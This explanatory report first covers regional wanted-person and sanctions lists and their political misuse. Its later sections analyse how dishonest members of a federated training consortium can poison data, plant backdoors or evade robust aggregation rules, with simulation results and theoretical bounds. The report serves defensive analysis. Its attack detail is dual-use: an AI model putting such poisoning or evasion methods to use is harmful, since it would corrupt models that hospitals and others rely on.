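Deleting an INTERPOL notice does not take a person off other organisations' lists. The Arab Interior Ministers' Council, an Arab League body, has its own database of wanted people. According to Red Notice Monitor, defence lawyers warn clients who have had a political Red Notice removed that border police may still stop them on a warrant from the Council. European countries share entry bans through the Schengen Information System, and the UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State.

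| List | Who can enter a name | Standard | Who reviews it | How a person gets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Interior Ministers' Council | Any member government | A national arrest warrant | Reportedly a committee that includes member governments | No working procedure known |
| Schengen entry bans | Any participating country | A national decision, for example that the person threatens security | The country that made the entry | That country deletes it, a court orders deletion, or another country grants residence |
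| UN Al-Qaida and Islamic State list | A Security Council committee, on a government's proposal | Association with either group | The committee, and an Ombudsperson if the person applies | The committee or the Security Council removes the name |

### The Arab Interior Ministers' Council

The Arab League founded the Arab Interior Ministers' Council in 1982. MENA Rights Group's *Understanding the Arab Interior Ministers' Council and its role in transnational repression* (2023) describes how a government uses the council to find someone who has left the country. The government sends its arrest warrant to the council's secretariat in Tunis, which passes it to a liaison office in every member country. Because those offices belong to interior ministries, they can search for the person within their own countries without waiting for a border check. The council reportedly circulated more than a thousand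 warrants in 2016, 80 of them for people wanted over terrorist acts.

A Legal Committee reportedly reviews the requests and considers objections, including from the wanted person, but it is unclear how anyone would file one. The committee includes representatives of the governments that send the warrants. The council's founding law does not mention human rights or give anyone a right to see a warrant or have it removed. According to MENA Rights Group's *INTERPOL’s role in facilitating transnational repression in the MENA region* (2026), people at risk of extradition cannot see warrants or have them removed in practice either.

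Hassan al-Rabea belongs to Saudi Arabia's Shi'a minority, and several of his relatives have been executed or are on death row. He reached Morocco in June 2022. In October, Saudi prosecutors issued a warrant accusing him of collaborating with terrorists, who they said had helped him leave the country illegally. The council circulated the request in November, and Moroccan police arrested him at Marrakech airport on 14 January 2023. A court in Rabat approved his extradition after a single hearing, and Morocco handed him over on 6 February.

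An Arab complaints body as slow as the CCF could not have helped al-Rabea unless it could also suspend a warrant immediately.

The Rabat court relied on the Arab Convention for the Suppression of Terrorism, which Arab interior and justice ministers adopted in 1998. Article 6 forbids extradition for political offences, but Article 2 says terrorism never counts as one. Article 1 defines terrorism as "any act or threat of violence, whatever its motives or purposes", that serves a criminal agenda and aims to cause harm such as panic or property damage. A government can therefore remove the protection for political offences by calling an opponent a terrorist, unless a judge checks that claim against the facts. The accusation against al-Rabea, as MENA Rights Group quotes it, describes no violence by him.

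A 1983 agreement on judicial cooperation has a similar gap. It does not treat attacks on kings and presidents as political offences, and MENA Rights Group says it also permits extradition for insulting them.

INTERPOL's protection is weaker for terrorism cases, too. Keith and Woolfson point out in *Interpol. What Does It Mean. What To Do If You Are Wanted* that a 1984 General Assembly resolution purports to exempt terrorism from Article 3, INTERPOL's ban on political activity. The CCF at least asks what the person is accused of doing. A narrower definition of terrorism would help people like al-Rabea. But terrorism cases made up fewer than one in twelve of the Arab council's warrants in 2016, so most of its requests would still need some other check.

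Other regional groups share data on similar terms. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia, India and several Central Asian countries, keeps a counter-terrorism database in Tashkent. Its 2001 convention makes terrorism, separatism and extremism grounds for extradition. The definitions refer to violence, but they also cover planning and abetting, which gives a government some room to include a peaceful campaigner for independence. The Commonwealth of Independent States, which links Russia with other former Soviet republics, has a separate system for wanted people. Neither organisation is known to have an independent body that can delete an entry.

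A court in the receiving country can also stop an extradition, but only if the government obeys it. Khalaf al-Romaithi was one of 94 Emiratis whom the United Arab Emirates tried in 2013 after they signed a petition for democratic reform. A court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison. Police in Jordan arrested him at Amman airport on 7 May 2023 at the Emirates' request. A judge granted bail the same day, but officers arrested him again the next day. His lawyer says the council had contacted the judge and suggested that al-Romaithi might flee. According to MENA Rights Group, the Amman court rejected the extradition request, but Jordan sent him to the Emirates on 12 May.

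INTERPOL and the council signed a cooperation agreement in 2022. Each must follow its own rules when it sends information, so what the council sends does not have to comply with INTERPOL's. INTERPOL told MENA Rights Group that it does not work with the council on notices or diffusions and cannot intervene in what members send through the council's channels. A Red Notice based on the council's data would still have to pass the Task Force, so the bigger risk is probably information that the two organisations exchange without a notice. MENA Rights Group wants INTERPOL to suspend or reform the cooperation until the council has independent oversight.

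### The Schengen Information System

The Schengen countries have abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders, so someone who enters one of them can usually travel on to the rest. They share a database of alerts for this reason. The Belgian police's *The Schengen Information System (SIS)* defines an alert as an entry about a person or object that the other countries are to act on. If the alert is an entry ban, they are to turn the person away.

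Lyudmyla Kozlovska, a Ukrainian who lived in Poland with her husband, runs the Open Dialogue Foundation, a human rights group that had criticised the Polish government. Poland entered a ban on her at the end of July 2018. When she landed in Brussels on 13 August, Belgian border police detained her and asked Poland whether the alert was valid. Poland confirmed it, and Belgium deported her to Kyiv after 15 hours, according to the Open Dialogue Foundation's timeline (2018). Verfassungsblog's *Schengen Entry Bans for Political Reasons?* (2018) explains that the shared border code required the other Schengen countries to refuse her entry. Belgium's query could catch a clerical error, but it couldn't test Poland's reasons for the ban.

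Poland's Internal Security Agency said it had "serious doubts" about how the foundation was financed. Kozlovska told reporters that the accusations were a smear campaign, according to Fox News. She had little chance of disproving them; the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Poland (HFHR) says that Polish law withholds the facts behind an alert when the authorities cite national security or public order, so the person has no effective way to contest it.

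The Polish Office for Foreigners upheld the entry, which was valid until 26 July 2023. The Open Dialogue Foundation reports that Belgium and Germany still gave Kozlovska short-term national visas, which she used to speak at hearings about the rule of law in Poland. Belgium later granted her a residence card. Parafianowicz and Godusławski (2019), in *Kozlovska’s name removed from the SIS list. Poland loses to the Foundation*, explain that the Schengen rules then required her name to be deleted from the shared system. She was removed from it four years early without Poland having to admit a mistake, though Poland could keep her on its national list.

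Most people with an entry ban can't expect this kind of help. Kozlovska had a public profile, a second home in Brussels and contacts who invited her to speak. EU rules let a person challenge an alert in the courts of any participating country, and the country that issued the alert must respect the final ruling. But a court can do little for someone who can't find out what they are accused of.

New entries can reach the shared system without a separate review. In another Polish case, which went to the European Court of Human Rights and appears on the legal site lagen.nu, the Office for Foreigners added a person to the national register of undesirable foreigners and sent the details to the Schengen system at the same time.

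Schengen and the Arab council both have closed memberships, so that alone does not explain why al-Rabea fared so much worse than Kozlovska. Belgium was willing to contradict Poland, and the Schengen rules allowed it to. Arab interior ministries may be less willing to contradict one another, since each may want the others to honour its own listings.

### How the UN list acquired an Ombudsperson

An entry on the UN list obliges every UN member to freeze the person's assets, refuse them entry or transit, and block arms sales to them. INTERPOL also publishes a special notice for people under UN sanctions. The committee that keeps the list has the same 15 members as the Security Council. In the list's early years, a listed person could not apply to an independent body for removal, and any one of the 15 members could block a removal.

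In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The European Union then froze his assets under a regulation that put the UN list into effect. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. He sued in the EU courts, which can annul an EU regulation but cannot delete a UN entry.

In September 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Kadi's favour. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council decision, and that the freeze had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. It gave the EU three months to fix the procedure. Kadi then received a short summary of the reasons for his listing, and the EU froze his assets again.

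If European courts kept annulling these freezes after the judgment, a listed person could move money through Europe and the Security Council's sanctions would lose much of their effect. According to the United Nations, the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, through resolution 1904, to review requests for removal. Pressure for change had come from several governments lobbying for fairer procedures as well as from the court.

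The EU's General Court annulled the second freeze in September 2010. It did not accept the new Ombudsperson as a substitute for a court, partly because removal still needed the agreement of the whole committee. In June 2011 the Security Council reversed that rule. Since then, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A single government can no longer block a removal by objecting in the committee, although a permanent member could still veto it in the Security Council.

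The committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012 after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case. The Court of Justice rejected the EU's final appeal in July 2013 because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations against him.

### What the Ombudsperson has achieved

The Ombudsperson first collects information from governments, then talks to the applicant, usually in person, and writes a report with a recommendation for the committee. The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the dates for one successful applicant, Yassine Chekkouri. His case went to the committee in June 2023. Gathering information took six months, and the interviews and report took another four. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 21 June 2024, and the committee removed Chekkouri from its list on 23 August, 14 months after the case began.

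The committee refused three other recent applicants on the day the Ombudsperson presented the report, but Chekkouri waited 63 days for his removal and another successful applicant, Lionel Dumont, waited 60. Those delays fit the 60-day rule and suggest that the committee let the deadline pass rather than voting to remove the names sooner.

By 28 March 2025, the committee had decided 105 requests that went through the whole process, granting 72 (69 per cent) and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). It removed 67 people and 28 organisations as a result. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* records another removal through the Ombudsperson in June 2025. The UN removed three more entries on 24 October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), but it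 is unclear from the announcement whether the Ombudsperson was involved.

The success rate is close to the CCF's 72 per cent for 2021 and, like that figure, cannot be applied to the whole list. The Ombudsperson had accepted only 112 requests in nearly 15 years, and believes that many listed people don't know they can apply.

Applicants now learn more from the Ombudsperson than from the CCF. Under rules adopted in 2024, each applicant receives the full report after the decision, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out. But the Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough reason to keep the name on the list today, not whether the committee was right to add it. Someone whose assets were frozen for ten years can therefore get off the list without any finding that the original entry was a mistake.

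The office also depends on the organisation whose list it reviews. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that is subject to budget approval. Richard Malanjum, who then held the post, had to cancel an interview with an applicant because of a UN cash shortage, which delayed the case by two months. Translation delays slowed other cases. Malanjum also had to remind governments that they should not try to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards an outcome. He announced his resignation in March 2025. The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the office.

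An ordinary applicant has to go through the Ombudsperson, but governments can still remove someone for political reasons without any of these steps. *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, reports that the Security Council took Syria's transitional president and interior minister off the list in 2025. Their removal had wide support because it would help Syria's economy recover.

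### Does abuse move to lists with fewer checks?

Sherif Osman, an Egyptian American commentator, posted a video calling for peaceful protest in Egypt during the COP27 climate conference. Police in Dubai arrested him on 6 November 2022 while he was visiting family. Prosecutors told him that INTERPOL had issued a Red Notice at Egypt's request. Later that month INTERPOL denied that the notice existed, and the prosecutors said the warrant had come from the Arab council, as Osman recounts in Just Security. He spent seven weeks in detention before the Emirates let him return to the United States, according to Freedom House's *TNR Watch February 20, 2025* (2025).

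Osman believes the council allows Arab governments "to do what they cannot do using Interpol". MENA Rights Group's *Politically Motivated Extraditions Are Abetting Transnational Repression* quotes him and reports a fear that governments will use the council more often because nobody oversees it. The fear is reasonable, but no published source has measured whether governments are doing this.

His own case is weak evidence for it. Egypt used the council, but there is no public evidence that INTERPOL had first refused an Egyptian request for him. The council is one of the region's two main channels for such requests, so Egyptian officials may have used it as a matter of routine.

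MENA Rights Group documented eight political extradition cases between Arab League countries from 2022 to 2025. Five people were extradited, two went free, and one had disappeared in custody and was still at risk of extradition. Eight cases are too few to reveal a trend, and campaigners may be finding more because they are looking harder. Fifteen organisations called for oversight of the council in February 2025, according to Middle East Eye's *Arab League arrest warrants facilitating repression, rights groups warn*.

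A better test would compare the dates of INTERPOL's refusals with the dates of the council's warrants. If the council often circulated a warrant soon after INTERPOL had refused a request for the same person, that would be good evidence that governments were switching lists. Each organisation has its own dates, but neither publishes them by name. The council's warrants reach only Arab League countries, so a government that switched to them would lose its reach over exiles in Europe. Exiles who travelled within the region could face extradition within weeks.

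## What a dishonest member can do in joint AI training

To mislead other countries, a police bureau has to name a person and describe a crime, so a reviewer has specific claims to question. A dishonest hospital in a training consortium only has to send an update, a list of perhaps millions of numbers in which no doctor could spot a lie. The members therefore have to work out in advance what a dishonest member could do and write it down in what engineers call a threat model.

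Suppose ten hospitals of equal size train a model to find tumours in scans, and one of them is dishonest.

### Writing the threat model

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists the capabilities that a threat model should specify. The table applies them to the dishonest hospital and also gives the hospital's aim.

| Question | Possible answers | The dishonest hospital |
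|---|---|---|
| What does it want? | To degrade the model, bias it on certain cases or plant a backdoor | Any of these |
| What does it know? | Nothing about the model, an old version or the current one | The current model, which it receives every round |
| What does it control? | Its data, its update or both | Both, if it runs its own training software |
| How often does it take part? | Once, occasionally or in every round | Every round |
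| Does it collude? | With nobody, with members in the same round or with members in other rounds | With nobody, unless a second hospital is dishonest |
| Can it change tactics during training? | Yes or no | Yes |

If the hospital makes the model worse in general, its own doctors get a worse model too, and another member may find that a model trained only on that member's scans does better. Bias on one kind of case and backdoors are both harder to notice. A backdoor's trigger can be something ordinary. The survey gives the example of a model that learns to classify all green cars as birds. A medical equivalent might miss tumours only in scans from one make of scanner.

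What a dishonest insider can corrupt also depends on their job at the hospital. A radiologist who labels scans can falsify data but probably can't edit the update. An engineer who maintains the training software can edit the update without altering any scans. The threat model should cover both, as well as whoever runs the server, who can change the joint model directly.

It should cover honest mistakes and software faults too, which the survey considers generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

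Collusion gives attackers more weight and lets them coordinate their updates. But *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) found in simulations that attackers can do serious harm without communicating.

### Falsified data and altered updates

A member that controls its update has at least as much power as one that controls only its data. It can directly send any update that falsified data would have produced. The training software limits which updates data can produce, but this member can also send updates outside those limits.

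Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, illustrate the limit of tampering only with training data, using a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Raising the larger number slightly raises the result by the same amount, while raising the smaller one slightly leaves the result unchanged. When the training software calculates how strongly the result responds to either number, it therefore gets 1 or 0, whatever data the member supplies. A member who edits the update directly can enter another value, such as 50.

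They simulated large phone networks that used plain averaging, and measured the joint model's accuracy under each kind of attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack | 0.1% of members falsify data | 0.01% of members alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

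Attackers who altered updates did more damage on all three datasets, even though there were only a tenth as many of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed fewer of these attackers because altering a phone's update requires breaking into its software, which is expensive on a large scale. A hospital that runs its own training software does not have that expense.

But overall accuracy can hide a lot of harm. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 participants, five of whom trained in each round. The dishonest ones relabelled their pictures of dogs as cats and otherwise followed the procedure. The table shows the drop in the share of dogs that the model recognised.

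| Dishonest participants | Fall in dogs recognised (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

With 40 per cent of participants dishonest, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its accuracy across all ten kinds of picture fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. If hospitals training a model together checked only its overall accuracy, they could fail to notice that it no longer made one of its diagnoses.

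One dishonest hospital in ten is closer to the 10 per cent row, where the harm is modest. But the participants in that table each held a random share of the pictures, and hospitals don't see patients at random. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which participants train a model on their own drawings. Simulations for the exercise suggest the outcome depends on how much of one class the attackers relabel. A single attacker should have little effect while honest participants contribute drawings of the same thing, but a group that relabels most of those drawings should change the model's answer within a few rounds. By the same reasoning, a specialist hospital with a tenth of all the scans, but most of the scans of one rare tumour, could harm that diagnosis far more than its overall share suggests.

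### A limit on what any defence can promise

Experiments test particular attacks on particular models, but *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proves a result that applies to every method of joint training.

Suppose m parties train a model together and an attacker controls k of them. The attacker alters a share p of what those k parties contribute. (Formally, the altered data must stay within a statistical distance p of honest data.) Choose any bad outcome, such as a finished model that misses one particular patient's tumour. Chance plays a part in training, because the model depends on which patients happen to be in the data, so the bad outcome has some probability μ even when everyone is honest. The attacker can raise that probability from μ to approximately

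μ^(1 − pk/m).

If one of five hospitals is fully corrupted, then k = 1, m = 5 and p = 1, so the exponent is 0.8. If μ is 0.05, that hospital can raise the probability to 0.05^0.8, or about 0.09, nearly double the original risk.

A simple case shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the model misses the tumour only if all five hospitals contribute an unlucky batch of scans, and each does so independently with probability 0.55. The probability of a miss is then 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. If one hospital deliberately contributes an unlucky batch, only the other four depend on chance, and the probability rises to 0.55⁴, or about 0.09.

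The same formula gives these results for other groups, again starting from 5 per cent:

| Corrupted members | Share of their data altered | Probability of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | All | 6.7% |
| 1 of 5 | Half | 6.7% |
| 1 of 5 | All | 9.1% |
| 2 of 5 | All | 16.6% |

The attacker in the proof uses only correctly labelled data. The dishonest hospital could therefore contribute genuine-looking scans with the right diagnoses, chosen to skew the model, and an auditor who checked the labels would find no errors.

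The theorem also applies to training methods with built-in defences, and to altered updates as well as altered data. A defence can still help by making the bad outcome less likely to begin with. For example, if it cuts μ from 0.05 to 0.01, one corrupted hospital in five can raise the risk only to about 0.025.

The theorem guarantees that some group of k members can have this effect, not that every group can, so a small hospital with unremarkable patients might achieve less. The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses the members at the start, cannot switch later, and can generate realistic samples of every party's data, including the honest parties'. The last assumption is generous, but Mahloujifar and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a secure system should withstand an attacker who has everything that might leak. The assumption is more plausible for a hospital whose patients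 resemble the other hospitals' patients than for a drug company guessing at a rival's compounds.

The theorem also requires the bad outcome to have some chance of happening without an attack, so it is not very informative about backdoors. An honestly trained model has almost no chance of learning that a grey square means "healthy". If that chance were one in a million, corrupting one hospital in five could raise it to about 16 in a million under the formula. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular kind of model can do much better. The theorem therefore gives a minimum for what a well-placed attacker can achieve, and experiments are needed to find out how much more is possible.

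### Backdoors under realistic conditions

Many of those experiments have made attacks too easy. Chen and colleagues built a test framework, TFLlib, to measure how much difference this makes. They simulated 100 participants, between one and ten of them dishonest, and the server drew ten of the 100 at random each round. The server used plain federated averaging with no special defence. The six datasets covered images, text and tables, including hospital records (Texas100), and the models ranged from simple networks to transformers, the design behind large language models.

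In the idealised runs, participants had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. The practical runs had uneven data, some slow devices and some failed connections. Chen and colleagues measured how often a backdoor worked over the last tenth of the training rounds, because a single good result at the end might be luck.

Several backdoors worked almost every time under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, one attack remained effective while three others did much worse. On the shopping records, one attack briefly reached a high success rate, but at the same setting the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed, a drop the other participants would surely have noticed. Adding more dishonest participants did not always help the attacker.

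Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk. Their results support this for backdoors, the only attacks for which they report a comparison between idealised and practical conditions. But several backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles under practical conditions, so the results don't show that the risk is small.

Random selection gives a phone network much of its protection. Some published attacks assume that a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server draws ten of 100 participants, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance that at least four of the ten are its own. (If the server never draws the same participant twice in one round, 69 are enough.) Attacking for several rounds in a row is harder still, because a given phone with a 10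 per cent chance of selection in each round has only a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in all five of five particular rounds.

### Why consortia get less protection

All ten hospitals take part in every round, so the dishonest one always has a tenth of the weight. In the phone network, an attacker would need to control ten of the 100 phones to have the same weight on average, and even then some rounds might include none of them.

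| | 100 phones, 10 drawn per round | 10 hospitals, all in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest participants | 10 | 1 |
| Their average share of the weight | 10% | 10% |
| Rounds with no dishonest participant | About 33% | None |
| Chance that a given participant joins five particular rounds | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |

These figures assume that everyone has the same amount of data and reports it honestly.

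Rounds without an attacker matter because honest training can repair damage from poisoning. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model could still become accurate if the poisoning stopped early, and that attackers did the most harm when they took part often and in the later rounds. A hospital that joins every round meets both conditions. It can also watch how the joint model responds and adjust its next update, whereas a phone may never take part in a second round.

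Some of the difficulties in the practical TFLlib runs would also affect hospitals. Hospitals treat different patients, so their data are uneven, and a backdoor that worked in a simplified simulation might fail. But hospitals have better computers and connections than phones, and nobody selects them at random. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore useful to a consortium mainly as a warning to test attacks on its own data, with a dishonest member present in every round.

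### Real consortia and the case for trusting them

Organisations already train models this way. In medicine, 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. In drug discovery, ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models without revealing their compounds to one another, in a project called MELLODDY that ended in 2022. In banking, the Chinese bank WeBank uses federated learning to predict credit risk, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues.

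Members of such groups have different incentives to cheat. A hospital gains little by damaging a model that its own doctors use. A drug company might benefit if its rivals relied on a worse model, provided it kept a better one for itself. A corrupt bank employee might want a backdoor that makes certain borrowers look safe, and could use the bank's access to plant it without the bank's approval.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think altered updates are unlikely to be a major risk in consortia, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They found that falsified data was "completely ineffective" in such groups, even when members' updates are simply averaged. That finding covers attempts to lower a model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't rule out harm to a single diagnosis of the kind Tolpegin and colleagues measured.

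Professional maintenance makes it harder for an outsider to break into a hospital's systems, but it gives little protection if the hospital's own managers or engineers are dishonest. INTERPOL's bureaus are also professional organisations bound by rules, and some have broken those rules for years. A contract deters a member only if the others can discover what it did and prove it. This may be harder in joint training than at INTERPOL, which can ask a bureau for the court papers.

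Chen, Shejwalkar, Tolpegin and their colleagues all simulated their attacks, so their results show what dishonest members could do, not how often real ones try. Tolpegin and colleagues cite one real incident, involving Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn from the Twitter users it talked to. Malicious users quickly taught it to produce offensive and racist language. However, Tay was open to the public, and its failure was obvious to anyone who read its posts.

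Poisoning in a consortium could be much harder to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85, because it has no unpoisoned model for comparison. So a consortium that has never detected an attack can't conclude that all its members have been honest.

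## Limiting and checking each member's influence on a joint model

A consortium can limit how far dishonest members move the joint model by replacing plain averaging with a robust aggregation rule.

Suppose seven hospitals train a model together, with their updates weighted equally. In one round, five honest hospitals send updates that would raise one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Two dishonest hospitals each send 10. The average of all seven is 3.6, more than three times the honest hospitals' average of 1.04.

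Weighting members' updates differently would not solve the problem. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no sum of updates with fixed weights can tolerate even one Byzantine member.

### Alternatives to the average

The server can instead take the median, the middle value when all seven are in order, which here is 1.1. It can also use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also average 1.1. If the dishonest hospitals sent 1,000 instead of 10, neither result would change. In a real model, the server repeats the calculation for every parameter.

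Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it, where n is the number of members and f is the number the server assumes are dishonest. It adds up the squared distances to those updates and keeps the update with the smallest total.

With seven hospitals and f = 2, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 has neighbours at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, so its total is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Each update of 10 has the other 10 as its nearest neighbour, but the next two are almost 9 away, so its total is about 157. Krum returns 1.0 because its total is the lowest of the seven.

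Norm clipping shrinks any update whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1.5, each dishonest update of 10 becomes 1.5, and the average of the seven updates is 1.17. Clipping does not check an update's direction, though. If the dishonest hospitals each sent −10, the server would shrink those updates to −1.5, and the average would fall to 0.31.

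FLTrust checks the direction of each member's update. The server trains on a small trusted dataset to produce a reference update, then gives more weight to members' updates that point in a similar direction.

| Rule | Result for the seven updates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.1 | Most members are honest and send similar updates |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | The server drops at least as many values from each end as there are dishonest members |
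| Krum | 1.0 | The server knows roughly how many members are dishonest, and one honest update can represent everyone |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | 1.17 | The limit suits honest updates, and few members are dishonest |
| FLTrust | Depends on the trusted data | The server is honest and its data resemble the members' data |

The last assumption is difficult for hospitals to meet. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, point out that the records needed for a trusted dataset cannot leave the hospitals that hold them. A public dataset might do instead, but it may contain few examples of a rare tumour. They also note that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean suppress a strange update but keep no lasting assessment of its sender, so a dishonest hospital can try again in the next round.

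### Honest members who look dishonest

If an honest hospital with unusual patients sends 3.0 in place of the 1.2, the five honest updates average 1.4. The median is still 1.1, and would be even if this hospital had sent 300. Krum still returns 1.0, so neither result reflects the unusual hospital. The trimmed mean gives that hospital too much weight and returns 1.7, because the two 10s take up both of the places it drops at the top and the 3.0 is kept.

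The dishonest hospitals can do more harm here by sending less conspicuous values. If both copy an honest hospital and send 1.0, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 1.0. The plain average is 1.29, closer to the correct 1.4.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, call this a mimic attack. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 25 participants, five of whom copied an honest participant. A separate test had 20 participants, all honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. The table shows the model's accuracy when participants held different kinds of data.

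| Rule | No attackers, some digits rare | Five of 25 copy an honest participant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When all participants held similar data, every rule scored above 90 per cent in both tests. With uneven data and no attackers, models trained with Krum or the median learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits, according to Karimireddy and colleagues. A hospital consortium using these rules could therefore end up with a model that misses rare tumours even if every member is honest.

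Centred clipping did well in both tests. It limits how far each update can be from an estimate of the average update, rather than limiting the update's length. The server's operator has to choose that limit, and the right choice depends on how much honest members' updates differ, which the operator doesn't know.

The server can also make the updates more alike before it applies a rule. In bucketing, it shuffles the updates, averages them in pairs and applies the rule to the averages. This raised the median's accuracy to 95.6 per cent in the test without attackers and to 78.6 per cent in the mimic test. But one dishonest hospital corrupts the average for its pair, so the share of corrupted inputs can double.

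Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example with the 3.0 and the two 10s, all five honest updates become 1.4 and each 10 becomes 5.02, so the median is exactly the honest average, 1.4. But if both dishonest hospitals send 1.0 instead, the median is still about 1.0 after mixing.

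### A limit that no rule can beat

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and the server's operator knows that one of them is dishonest but not which one. Nine send an update of 1 and one sends 3. The nine honest updates average 1.22 if the hospital that sent 3 is honest, and 1 if it is dishonest. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule for estimating the honest average gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them.

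With four dishonest hospitals, if four hospitals send 3 and six send 1, the honest average could be 1 or 2.33, and the unavoidable error is six times as large.

Karimireddy and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove a lower bound on the error of any training method. The error grows in proportion to f/n, the dishonest share, multiplied by a measure of how much the honest members differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a stronger bound. In its simplest form it is

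ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(n − 2f) × G².

Here ε is the error a method can guarantee, measured as the gap between the model's loss on the honest members' data and the lowest possible loss. G² measures how much the honest members differ, as an upper limit on the average squared distance between their gradients (the model changes computed from each member's own data) and the mean of those gradients. The constant μ describes how sharply the loss rises away from its lowest point. For ten hospitals, the two bounds grow as follows.

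| Dishonest hospitals | f/n | f/(n − 2f) | Minimum ε if G² and μ are both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 |

The minimum error is therefore 16 times as large with four dishonest hospitals as with one. With five, half the members are dishonest and no method can guarantee anything.

The limit can be lower than half. Allouah and colleagues also consider members who differ more when the model is far from its best. They describe this increase with a number B, and the denominator becomes n − (2 + B²)f. Every method then fails once the dishonest share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is a quarter if B² is 2. In a test on MNIST, they gave each of ten honest members images of only one digit and added between one and nine dishonest members. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with four rules, and all four failed once more than a quarter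 of the members were dishonest.

Both bounds describe the worst case. If a single model can fit every honest member's data perfectly, the honest updates converge as training goes on and the limit disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues expect sufficiently large models to fit the data this well in most realistic settings. This seems less likely if hospitals label similar scans differently. The bounds also apply to overall loss, so a model with a very small error could still contain a backdoor.

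### Attackers who adapt to the rule

A dishonest member that knows the server's rule can keep its updates within the range the rule accepts and still push the model a little each round. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight rules against attacks that hide this way. The table shows the accuracy of seven of these rules on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20 members, under an attack called "a little is enough".

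| Rule | No attack | 10% dishonest | 60% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Two dishonest members out of 20 were enough to defeat the median and the trimmed mean. The median also lowered the model's performance by 20 percentage points when nobody attacked. FLGuardian, a 2025 defence that compares updates layer by layer, worked well against two dishonest members but not against twelve.

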